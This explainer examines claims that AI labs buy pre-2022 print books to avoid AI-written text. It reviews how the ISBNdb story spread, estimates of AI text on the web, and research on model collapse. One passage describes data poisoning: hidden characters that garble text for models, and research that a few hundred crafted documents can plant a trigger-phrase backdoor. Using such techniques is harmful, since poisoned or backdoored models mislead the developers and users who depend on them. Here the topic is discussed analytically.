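# Pre-AI print books as a source of text free of AI-generated contamination

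## What was claimed for old print books in July 2026

Pre-AI print books are books printed before the public had access to AI systems that could write fluent text. People who discuss them usually put the cutoff at 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that AI companies were buying old printed books in bulk, cutting them up and scanning the pages. According to the outlets, the companies were doing this because AI-written text is spreading across the web and AI developers have nearly used up the human writing there.

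A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts those numbers so that the model can predict text. Software first cuts a huge corpus into tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Tokens are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so a 75,000-word book is roughly 100,000 tokens. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. After trillions of tokens, the model's predictions follow the patterns of its corpus, both good and bad.

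Much of that corpus comes from web crawls, which are dated, automatically gathered copies of a large part of the public web. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) says that many language models rely on website text and that books have also played an important role. So developers wanted books before anyone advertised them as a source free of AI text. In June 2025, The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were turning to libraries for training material, and described a Harvard collection of nearly a million volumes, some from the fifteenth century.

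Since chatbots came into wide use, new web crawls have also picked up pages that models wrote. AI-text contamination is the unplanned presence of such text in a corpus meant for human writing. (Researchers also use "contamination" for the leaking of test questions into training data, which is a separate problem.) Synthetic data is text that a model generates on purpose for training, so developers know its source and can check it before use, whereas contamination is unlabelled. Because a model learns the patterns in its pretraining corpus, one trained on earlier models' output can pick up their mistakes and their narrow range of expression. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety that can build up when this happens over successive generations of models.

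### ISBNdb's sales pitch

The argument for buying old books because they contain no AI-generated text entered the English-language news on 21 July 2026, when 404 Media published *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. The rest of the headline gave the reason, that the books are "free of AI slop", a scornful term for mass-produced AI output. The report concerned ISBNdb, a company that sells book data organised by ISBN, the identifying number in a book's barcode. ISBNdb's website offered to acquire printed books for AI labs. According to TechSpot, the company advertised orders of 1,000 to 1 million second-hand books from libraries, retailers and private owners, and promised that its catalogue would help buyers avoid duplicate titles.

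ISBNdb ran several arguments together on those pages. They are easier to judge apart, because they do not all favour the same books.

One claim was about quality. In copy that 404 Media quoted, the company described books as "curated, peer-reviewed, domain-specific human knowledge", with a structure that a web crawl cannot match. This is somewhat overstated, since academic presses send manuscripts to referees but cookbooks and celebrity biographies aren't peer-reviewed. The quality argument also doesn't depend on a book's age. An editor at a good press does much the same work on a book in 2026 as in 2006, so a buyer who wanted only dense, edited prose would have no reason to exclude books published after 2022.

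ISBNdb wrote that printed books from before the era of language models are "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination". The guarantee comes from the publication date. A buyer doesn't need to run an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a passage, on a book from 1994, because no model existed that could have written it. For a web page from last month, the buyer has only the detector's estimate. ISBNdb gave model collapse as the reason to care, and the report's author, Emanuel Maiberg, accepted the point. In the excerpt that The Living Library published, he writes that ISBNdb "correctly notes" how much AI text a scraper is now likely to collect, and that this "could result in" collapse. The July coverage did not discuss the experiments that test whether it does.

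ISBNdb also marketed old books as protection from data poisoning, the planting of text designed to make a model misbehave after training on it. Some authors who object to the scraping of their work now use this tactic. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books*, the fullest account of this part of the pitch, describes how they borrow tricks from tools such as Nightshade, a program first made to protect artists' images, and add characters that look normal to a human reader but garble the passage for a model. Books from before 2022 predate these tools. ISBNdb's blog cited research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that as few as 250 to 500 crafted documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase, in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

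That is true of most of the tools, but it protects a developer less than the pitch implied. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model whatever the size of the corpus, a lab that trains on a million clean books and a current web crawl is still exposed to any poison in the crawl. Only a lab that replaced all of its recent web text would benefit.

The rest of ISBNdb's pitch concerned law and reputation. A lab that buys printed books and keeps the receipts can show where its text came from, and ISBNdb argued that second-hand purchases cost authors nothing, since the books had already earned them all they would. It also acknowledged that destructive scanning looks bad. The operator cuts off a book's spine, runs the loose pages through a fast scanner, and discards the paper. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026), the company says that "the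 optics problem is real" and promises every client a strict nondisclosure agreement. Even if the web held no AI-generated text, a lab could want legally safe text and want to keep quiet about how it got it.

Maiberg paired the advertisement with an account from an anonymous bookseller, who used to sell about 20 books in a good week and had been selling hundreds a week since April. The bookseller suspected that AI companies were buying them. In a passage reprinted in skybrian-links' *AI companies are buying tons of old books*, Maiberg wrote that he had seen no evidence that ISBNdb had arranged those sales or that the customer was an AI company. His report therefore contained a seller's account of why labs ought to want old books and a surge in orders from unidentified buyers. The headline connected the two with the word "because", although no buyer had given that reason.

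### How the claim travelled

Several sites repeated the story without Maiberg's caution. A day later, Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, wrote on Boing Boing that one company was meeting the need for human text "by buying old printed books in bulk". The summary line presented the order sizes ISBNdb had advertised, 1,000 to 1 million pre-2022 books, as purchases that firms were making. The Next Web's headline called old books "the last slop-free data left", a much stronger claim than ISBNdb's, since a text can be clean without being the only clean text. PC Gamer's *AI companies are anonymously buying and destroying millions of books* reported that Anthropic and other developers were hiring middlemen like ISBNdb, which Maiberg had said he could not show. TechSpot repeated much of the sales copy but said that nobody had directly confirmed a link between the purchases and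 particular AI companies.

The Greek magazine LiFO covered the story on 22 July and gave purity as the only motive. Its headline, *Οι εταιρείες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης αγοράζουν παλιά βιβλία επειδή δεν περιέχουν κείμενα AI* (2026), translates as "AI companies are buying old books because they contain no AI text". The standfirst describes the search for old books as an escape from AI's own rubbish and adds that texts from before 2022 count as "clean", even if some of the books have their spines removed when they are turned into data.

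Two reports from continental Europe gave a different reason for the demand. On 22 June, a month before the 404 Media report, *Jagd auf alte Bücher* ("The hunt for old books"), from the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, described bulk orders reaching second-hand dealers in Germany. It said developers had largely used up the freely accessible text on the web and now wanted specialist works in regional history, law, linguistics and economics, which contain older stages of the language and shades of style that the web lacks. It did not give AI-written text as a reason. In Poland, *AI uczy się na starych książkach* (Cygan, 2026) summarised a similar explanation from the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* on 24 July, that text on the web was "largely exhausted" or else out of reach behind technical barriers and copyright law.

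On 27 July the Polish technology site GeekWeek gave both explanations. Its article *Giganci AI kupują i niszczą stare książki. Trwa wielkie skanowanie* ("AI giants are buying and destroying old books. The great scanning is under way") says developers choose books from the analogue era because the internet's resources have run out and because algorithms have polluted online data with their own output. The article also says the purchases are meant to supply models with new knowledge that was not available on the internet. This third reason can hold even if the web is neither polluted nor exhausted, since a local history that nobody ever digitised would still be new to a model. A summary published the next day, Piwoński's *Giganci AI masowo niszczą książki. Internet przestaje jej wystarczać* (2026), put the shortage of good text first and treated AI-written material as an additional problem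 that "may" worsen later models.

GeekWeek also reported that an estimated 700,000 volumes had been bought up in Germany and 3 million worldwide, but did not say whose estimate this was. The SRF report attributes the same figures to one German dealer, who was guessing at the size of a trade he saw only part of. His guess may be about right, but the larger figure was no longer attributed to anyone by the time Piwoński repeated it.

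### The withdrawal

ISBNdb took the offer down within days. It removed the main sales page on 28 July, according to the text of 404 Media's follow-up article, which a forum user, Nobody_Special, posted. In its first notice, the company said that the page had been "part of exploring demand" and that it had chosen "to pivot away from that direction". In a statement that 404 Media published on 30 July, it called the page "a test of market interest" and said that "ISBNdb has never purchased, scanned, or sold a book", for AI training or any other purpose. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) reported the next day that the company had also told Fortune it had never launched the service.

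The denial can be doubted, because it came after nine days of bad publicity and a page promising secrecy on "every engagement" suggests there were some. But Maiberg had found no sale that went through ISBNdb, and a company with a large catalogue and no warehouse might put up such a page to test demand. Some outlets kept repeating the claim after the denial. On 1 August, Udinmwen (2026) still wrote in *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* that a data broker "quietly ships millions of rare books" to AI labs.

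If the denial is true, the most quoted statement of the purity argument came from a firm with no customers for it. The pitch is then evidence of what a seller thought AI labs might pay for, but weak evidence of what they do pay for. Labs may still buy old books. Court records show that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, and 404 Media later hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of 1,000 books and followed it to an Amazon facility in Las Vegas, according to FlowingData. But the withdrawal removes the July coverage's main basis for explaining why anyone buys old books.

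### The reasoning in six links

The argument may be sound even though a salesman made it. The July reports contain two arguments with the same conclusion. The purity argument is that AI text is spoiling the web and old books are free of it. The supply argument is that developers need more human text than the web can still give them. A developer concerned only with purity can use any text from before 2022, including books scanned years ago. One that needs more supply has to find text it does not already have, and a monograph from 2024 is as good as one from 1984 if a person wrote it. Old, undigitised, printed books are the obvious thing to buy only if the two arguments are combined, as GeekWeek did.

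Spelled out, the combined case has six links.

1. The web is filling with AI-written text. This is a claim about quantity: how much of what people now publish online comes from models, and how much of that ends up in the crawls developers use.

2. Such text harms the models that train on it. The reports mostly said that it "could" or "may". A developer deciding whether to buy a warehouse of books needs to know how large the harm is at the proportions found in a real corpus, with human text still in the mix.

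3. Clean text cannot be had more easily elsewhere. Hardly anyone argued for this link in July, although The Next Web's headline asserts it. The purity argument cannot do without it: a lab that already holds enough clean text, or can filter it out of a crawl cheaply, has no need to cut up books to get more.

4. Human text is running out. Data exhaustion is the point at which training runs would use all the human-written text available to them. "Available" is ambiguous here. GeekWeek wrote as if developers had read everything on the web, while *Gazeta Wyborcza* counted text that exists but that locks and copyright keep out of reach. The second kind of shortage can ease or worsen with a court ruling, without anybody writing a word.

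5. Old books are clean. For this the date of printing has to be as good a guarantee as ISBNdb made it out to be, and the text has to come through scanning and OCR (optical character recognition, the conversion of page images into text) in a usable state.

6. Old books hold enough useful text to matter. Pretraining consumes trillions of tokens, so a few thousand spotless volumes would disappear in it. The books have to supply text in quantity, and the text has to improve a model by more than the same money would if the developer spent it on something else.

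## How much of the web is written by AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about a quarter of the pages in a large public web crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. It is the most careful test so far of the claim that the web is filling with AI-written text. Other figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74%. They differ mainly because they measure different things, such as new pages or all pages, and articles written mostly by a model or pages with any trace of AI text. Detector errors explain some of the remaining difference. All of these figures are below Europol's 2022 forecast, quoted in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

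### Detectors and word counts

An AI-text detector assesses one document at a time. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Open Pangram, for instance, is a small language model that the detection company Pangram trained further on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. It scores each new text from 0 to 1. Binoculars, an open-source detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text (the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token). Language models tend to predict each other's text well, but they also predict some human text well. Binoculars therefore divides the perplexity by a baseline, which measures how badly one model predicts a second model's predictions at each point in the same text. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

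Whoever runs a detector has to pick a threshold and count the texts on the wrong side of it. That count contains two kinds of error. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, is the share of AI texts that it catches. If s is the true share of AI texts, then

flagged rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

and solving for s gives

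s = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a sample, catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 4% of human ones. Then the share of AI text in the sample is s = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.093, or about 9%. The same detector would flag 4% of a sample with no AI text in it, so false positives matter most where AI text is scarce.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the error rates, which vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark collection. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mix English with another language. Hardly anyone was publishing model-written text then, so nearly all of these flags must be mistakes. They clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A researcher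 who used the benchmark's 1% in the example above would report 12% instead of 9%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a labelled collection of real AI-written web pages. Researchers make their own test texts or borrow a benchmark. At the threshold Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI texts in RAID, an English benchmark built largely from 2023-era models, but only 36% of those in a multilingual benchmark. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors. Pangram's commercial model made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but the test used only 20 human and 20 AI samples at each length. Binoculars flagged 35% of human-written snippets of ten words or fewer as AI. Nearly all of the estimates therefore leave out comments and short reviews.

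The other method estimates the share of AI-written text in a whole body of writing, without judging single documents. Models overuse certain words, so those words become more frequent as model-written text spreads. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 11 of every 1,000 that a model writes. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's press releases, the estimated share of model-written sentences is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. This is the detector formula again, with one word used as a very poor detector, and combining many words makes a much better one.

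Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied this approach to consumer complaints, corporate press releases, LinkedIn job postings and up to 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. They took human word frequencies from documents written in 2021, or 2019 for the UN. To get the model's word frequencies, they had a language model summarize real documents and then expand the summaries, which kept the subject matter the same. They then estimated the share of text that a model wrote or changed in each month from January 2022 on, using up to 2,000 records per month, or in each quarter for the UN. This share is closer to what matters for training than a count of documents. However, developers can't use the method to identify which documents to discard, and it depends on current knowledge of how models write.

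Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI go out of date quickly. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a data essay for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 a year later, and was still 26 in 2026. The rate of em dashes hardly changed until 2024 and then doubled. Neither measure alone is enough to show when AI writing spread, because the vocabulary levelled off at about the time em dashes began to increase.

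### New pages

Most of the high figures describe new pages. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each of 33 months, from August 2022 to May 2025, using the earliest archived copy of each page. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly archived pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The researchers did not correct for detector error. Some of the pages were probably old, since a page can exist for years before the Archive first copies it, and including them would make 35% slightly too low for pages that really were new.

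Two widely quoted figures come from search-marketing firms, which help companies rank well in search results. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, reports that AI wrote most of the text in 49.9% of English articles published online in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite took 55,400 articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many developers use. It averaged the results of three AI detectors and counted an article when more than half of it came from a model, with some exceptions for how each detector reports mixed text. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

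Graphite reports that its detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and on average missed fewer than 2% of the test articles that the researchers generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors barely changes the result. But the test articles were unedited model output, and drafts that people have revised are probably harder to detect. The sample also covers only pages with article markup, code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. This excludes shop pages, forums and most small-business sites, and the sites that use the markup may be the ones most interested in cheap articles that attract searchers.

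*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports on a sample of 900,000 English pages, one per domain, that were first found in April 2025 by the crawler of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs' own detector flagged some AI text on 74.2% of the pages but classed only 2.5% as wholly AI-written, so nearly all the flagged pages were classed as mixed. Law gives no error rates for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to release to its customers. Error rates are especially important when counting pages with *any* AI text, because one wrongly flagged passage is enough to misclassify a page. If a detector checks 20 passages on a page and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will class about a third of entirely human-written pages as mixed.

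### All pages

Most web pages predate this year, and each crawl collects them along with new ones. Bestvater and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on them. It flagged 10% of all sampled pages from the July 2026 snapshot, but 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center's notes on method say that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code and that these are not a random subset. The 35% figure therefore applies only to dated pages, not to all recent ones.

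Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and detector, with a much larger sample and a full correction for error. They scored 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. In addition to Open Pangram, they ran Binoculars on pages with English text. They then used a statistical model to jointly estimate the detectors' error rates and the AI share, separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site. For August 2026, they estimated an AI share of about 24% of pages, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) of 22.9% to 24.4%. For English-only pages, the share was 32.8%.

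That is more than three times Pew's 10% for English pages in a crawl one month earlier. Detector error explains only a small part of the gap. With Pew's own false-positive rate of about 1% and sensitivity of 72%, the formula turns 10% into roughly 13%. The rest must come mostly from the choice of threshold and from which text the researchers scored. Visokay and colleagues scored only the main text of each page and excluded pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. Pew scored the full body text, where menus and notices may have diluted the signs of AI writing, and used a threshold of 0.2, the score at which Open Pangram best matched the company's commercial detector.

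The 24% estimate is probably less certain than its narrow interval implies. On real web pages, Binoculars flagged human pages about as often as AI ones, so its TPR minus its FPR, the denominator of the correction formula, was close to zero. The estimate therefore relies mainly on Open Pangram. There were no labelled web pages to check against, so a rise in AI text looks the same as a change in how well the detector catches it. The correction assumes that any such change happened once, at the start of 2022, and was fairly small. The corrected figures also attribute between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 to AI, depending on the kind of site, when practically none existed. On the other hand, the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, which, according to the paper, should lower the estimate. It seems fair to conclude that between a tenth and a third of crawled English pages show signs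 of AI writing, and that the share is rising.

| Source | Pages counted | What made a page count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI text | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
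| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for error | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for error | 24% |

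The trend is also in dispute. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Over about the same period, Visokay and colleagues found the AI share of all pages growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years before. If the AI share of new pages were flat, the share of all pages would still rise as new pages replaced old ones, but the rise should slow as the two shares converged. Because it sped up instead, Graphite's plateau probably doesn't extend to the pages it leaves out, such as business sites and text that a model only edited, unless site owners have started replacing their pages much faster.

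### Newspapers, Wikipedia and new books

The more carefully edited parts of the web have less AI text, though they aren't free of it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with more in small local outlets and in subjects such as weather and technology. In a separate set of 45,000 opinion pieces, those from the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as the same papers' news articles. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any use of AI, so a developer relying on labels to find AI text would miss almost all of it.

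The best-known estimate for Wikipedia is now mostly of historical interest. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles and a smaller share of German, French and Italian ones. Subtracting the false positives gives a lower bound of about 4% for English. The flagged articles were often self-promotional or slanted, and Wikipedia's editors tend to delete such articles.

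New books matter more directly to the July story because a buyer could in principle order them too. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released as e-books between January 2023 and March 2026. A detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20% of the novels, a smaller share in another 17.1%, and none in 62.9%. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, cites a higher estimate, that more than half of Amazon's releases in 2025 contained AI text, but cautions that such estimates depend on the detector.

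These numbers give some support to ISBNdb's cutoff date, since a random new book is no longer a safe source of human prose. However, the numbers come mostly from romance, fantasy and thrillers, which authors can publish without an editor. Self-published titles were about 84% of the 4.17 million that received an ISBN in the United States in 2025, but they are a much smaller part of what a university library buys. A lab looking for recent monographs in law or chemistry would learn little about them from this sample.

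### What reaches a training corpus

The purity argument depends on the AI-written share of the tokens a developer trains on, because any harm from AI text to a model would occur during training. No lab appears to have published that number for a current model. The studies above measured the share of new pages fairly well and the share of all crawled pages less well. They counted pages rather than words, so a long human essay with one AI-edited paragraph can count as much as a page of pure spam. They also measured only what a crawler can reach, which leaves out apps, sites behind logins and most social media.

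A developer's corpus can easily contain less AI text than the latest crawl, partly because developers can use old crawls as well as new ones. Based on the trend that Visokay and colleagues estimated, roughly 6% of pages would contain AI text in a corpus that pooled equal amounts of every crawl since January 2019. Removing duplicates would probably raise that figure, since pages that recur from crawl to crawl tend to be older. A corpus that stops before 2023 should contain almost no AI text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which experimented on such a corpus, expects it to contain only a small amount.

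The share of pages with AI text also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least-connected group, made up of small businesses and personal sites. The two least-connected groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses, against about 6% on .edu and .gov. A developer who favours well-linked and institutional sites, even for reasons unrelated to AI, would avoid much of the AI text.

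Quality filters are of limited help in keeping AI-generated text out of training data. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public pretraining corpus, starts from Common Crawl and discards much of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb for machine-made nonsense from a tool that traps crawlers and found one page; its reconstruction of the filters kept 3% of such pages. But a competent chatbot article has correct grammar and tidy paragraphs, so a filter that selects for those features is unlikely to reject it. Developers can also run detectors on the corpus, but detectors make the errors described above.

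Blocking by websites may increase the share of AI text in training data. Many publishers now tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away, though to varying extents. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that this uneven blocking may tilt training corpora toward low-quality content. If sites with paid writers and editors are the most likely to block crawlers, the pages that remain open will contain a higher share of AI text than the web as a whole, and a lab without licences for the blocked sites will collect a higher share than a reader would encounter.

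## How training on model output degrades a model

The earliest experiments on model collapse left out nearly all human text. In each round, researchers trained a model on the previous model's output, then discarded that output and used the new model's output for the next round. This method, called replacement, shows most clearly how the damage builds up, but it is an extreme case. Keeping human text in the training data changes the results considerably.

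The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). It distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, such as rare words and little-known facts. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

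Other researchers define collapse more loosely or more strictly. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any rise in error to error that grows without limit. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while a second group took it as evidence that collapse had not happened.

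### Three sources of error

The main source of error is that a model learns from a finite sample of text, in which rare patterns appear too often or not at all by chance. The next model learns those accidents as if they were features of the language and adds sampling errors of its own. This error shrinks as the sample grows.

A second error comes from limits on what the model can represent. Suppose the data form two separate humps, like the heights of two different groups, and the model can represent only one. Even with unlimited data, the model will put a lot of probability in the gap between the humps, where few real cases fall. On its own, this error appears in the first generation and does not grow after that, because a one-hump model can copy another one-hump model perfectly.

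Training can also go wrong when the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough, because the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters favours some solutions over others and may minimise a quantity that is not quite the right one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still explains collapse by these three errors, which come from limited data, limited flexibility and the training procedure. The errors interact. For example, a more flexible model may fit the real distribution better but may also reproduce chance features of its sample more closely.

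The settings used to generate text can also remove rare text that the model has learned correctly. Many programs avoid unlikely tokens because the output then reads better. One common setting, top-p sampling, picks only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%.

### A shrinking bell curve

Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse. Suppose the original data follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with variance σ². Draw n numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable:

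m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

v = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n

The next step is to draw n numbers from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat. The model has the right shape and the fit is exact, so the only error comes from sampling.

On average, v comes out slightly too small. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. The expected value of v is (1 − 1/n)σ², so after k generations the expected variance is

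(1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ².

With n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance after 100 generations. A few runs that keep a large variance pull up this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. With n = 100, the median variance falls to about 36% of σ² after 100 generations, while the average stays at σ² because a shrinking minority of runs have very large variances.

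The mean also drifts, because each generation shifts it a little at random and nothing pulls it back. In the maximum-likelihood example, it typically ends up about 0.8 of an original standard deviation away after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this unlimited growth, since the vanishing variance contributes only a bounded amount.

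This degradation slows as samples get larger. According to Suresh and colleagues, the number of generations before the variance is likely to fall below a given level grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value.

### A fact that disappears

Rare facts are much more fragile. Suppose that one statement in every 1,000 in a body of text gives a particular fact, and that a very simple model learns only how often each statement occurs in a random sample of 1,000. The probability that the fact is missing from the sample is

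(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a word appears once in a model's training text. The model uses each word as often as that text does, and each later model trains on the same amount of text written by the one before it. If the word is missing from the first model's output, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. If the word survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. After ten generations, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 84%.

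A fact stated only once in a corpus has about a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation, whether the corpus holds a thousand statements or a trillion. Only repeating the fact more often in the corpus protects it. Suresh and colleagues show that an item with λ copies in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. A fact with 100 copies therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a fact with one copy has a chance of about 2%.

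This explains how two very different claims about the speed of collapse can both be right. In the same simple model, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time until only one statement remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of how varied the original data are. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a model that had lost every fact stated only once or twice would be a poor reference work long before then.

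A real language model, unlike a table of frequencies, gives some probability to sentences it has never seen. A sentence missing from the training data can therefore reappear in the model's output if the model can work it out from general patterns. The model may well recover a missing arithmetic sum, for example, but it could only guess the missing birth date of a minor painter.

### The OPT experiment

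Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on language using OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They fine-tuned the model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, and cited carbon emissions as the reason for not pretraining one from scratch. The text was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

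They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the next generation's training data, equal in size to the original. The researchers repeated this for nine generations and ran the sequence five times. One version of the experiment kept no original text and trained for five epochs, or full passes over the data. The other trained for ten epochs and included a random 10% of the original text in each generation.

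When the training data included no original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points, to around 60 at worst. When 10% of the original text was kept, the damage was minor, and the perplexity graph in Shumailov and colleagues runs only from 32 to 42. The number of epochs also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text. Even the worst models predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT had before fine-tuning.

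Over the generations, the models lost variety, producing more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also introduced errors, producing some text that the first model would practically never have written. In the paper's example, the first model continues a prompt about medieval church towers with somewhat inaccurate sentences about architecture. The fifth generation lists languages, and the ninth lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases to test whether repetition was the cause, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

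Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that perplexity in the 2023 preprint's curves rises at first, then falls and settles between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. They argue that the models collapsed only in the sense that they started to make things up, not in the sense that error grew without limit or that the tails of the distribution were lost.

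Some features of the design probably made the damage worse, and others hid it. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it removes unusual text much faster than the sampling in the worked examples. But every generation began from a model already trained on human text, and each continuation followed a real Wikipedia passage, so even the version with "no original data" contained a good deal of human influence.

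### Image models trained from scratch

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a new image model from scratch in every generation. They used StyleGAN2, which generates faces, and a diffusion model that generates handwritten digits. When they trained only on synthetic images, which they call a worst case, quality and diversity fell steadily over five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger each time, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease.

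The researchers also tested settings that favour typical images over unusual ones, which operators often use because the pictures look better. Image quality held steady or improved, but diversity fell even faster. The digit model still drew clear digits, but its drawings of each digit grew more and more alike.

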